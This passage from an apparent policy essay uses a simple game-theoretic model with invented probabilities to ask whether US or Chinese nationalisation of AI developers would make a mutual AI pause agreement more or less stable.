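If only one country owns its developers, the other country gets most of the reassurance. In the earlier model, private developers had a 63% chance of complying with a pause and a moderately tempted state owner had a 76% chance. Halting was worthwhile for a country only if the other side's chance of complying was above 67%. If the United States nationalised its developers while China's stayed private and hard to control, Beijing would face a 76% chance that the other side complied, so halting would be worthwhile. Washington would face a 63% chance, so it would walk away. If only China nationalised its developers,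 Beijing would walk away instead.

Ownership on both sides raises each government's estimate to 76%, but it also gives each of them income and prestige to lose. That adds b to the value of racing and raises the threshold to (2 + b)/3. A deal then works only if

(2 + b)/3 < 0.76, which means b < 0.28.

Laws that matched a state owner's 76% would avoid this problem, because neither government would have a new reason to race. The numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. One government's purchase can't make up for the other's lack of control, and purchases by both would give each a new reason to race.

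Beijing can already give orders to its AI developers, so American nationalisation would make the two governments' control more similar. But China could see it as an attempt to win an AI race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that the mere possibility of one country winning could set off an arms race, and that China doesn't yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If Washington merged its developers into a national project before reaching a pause agreement, China might start racing in response.
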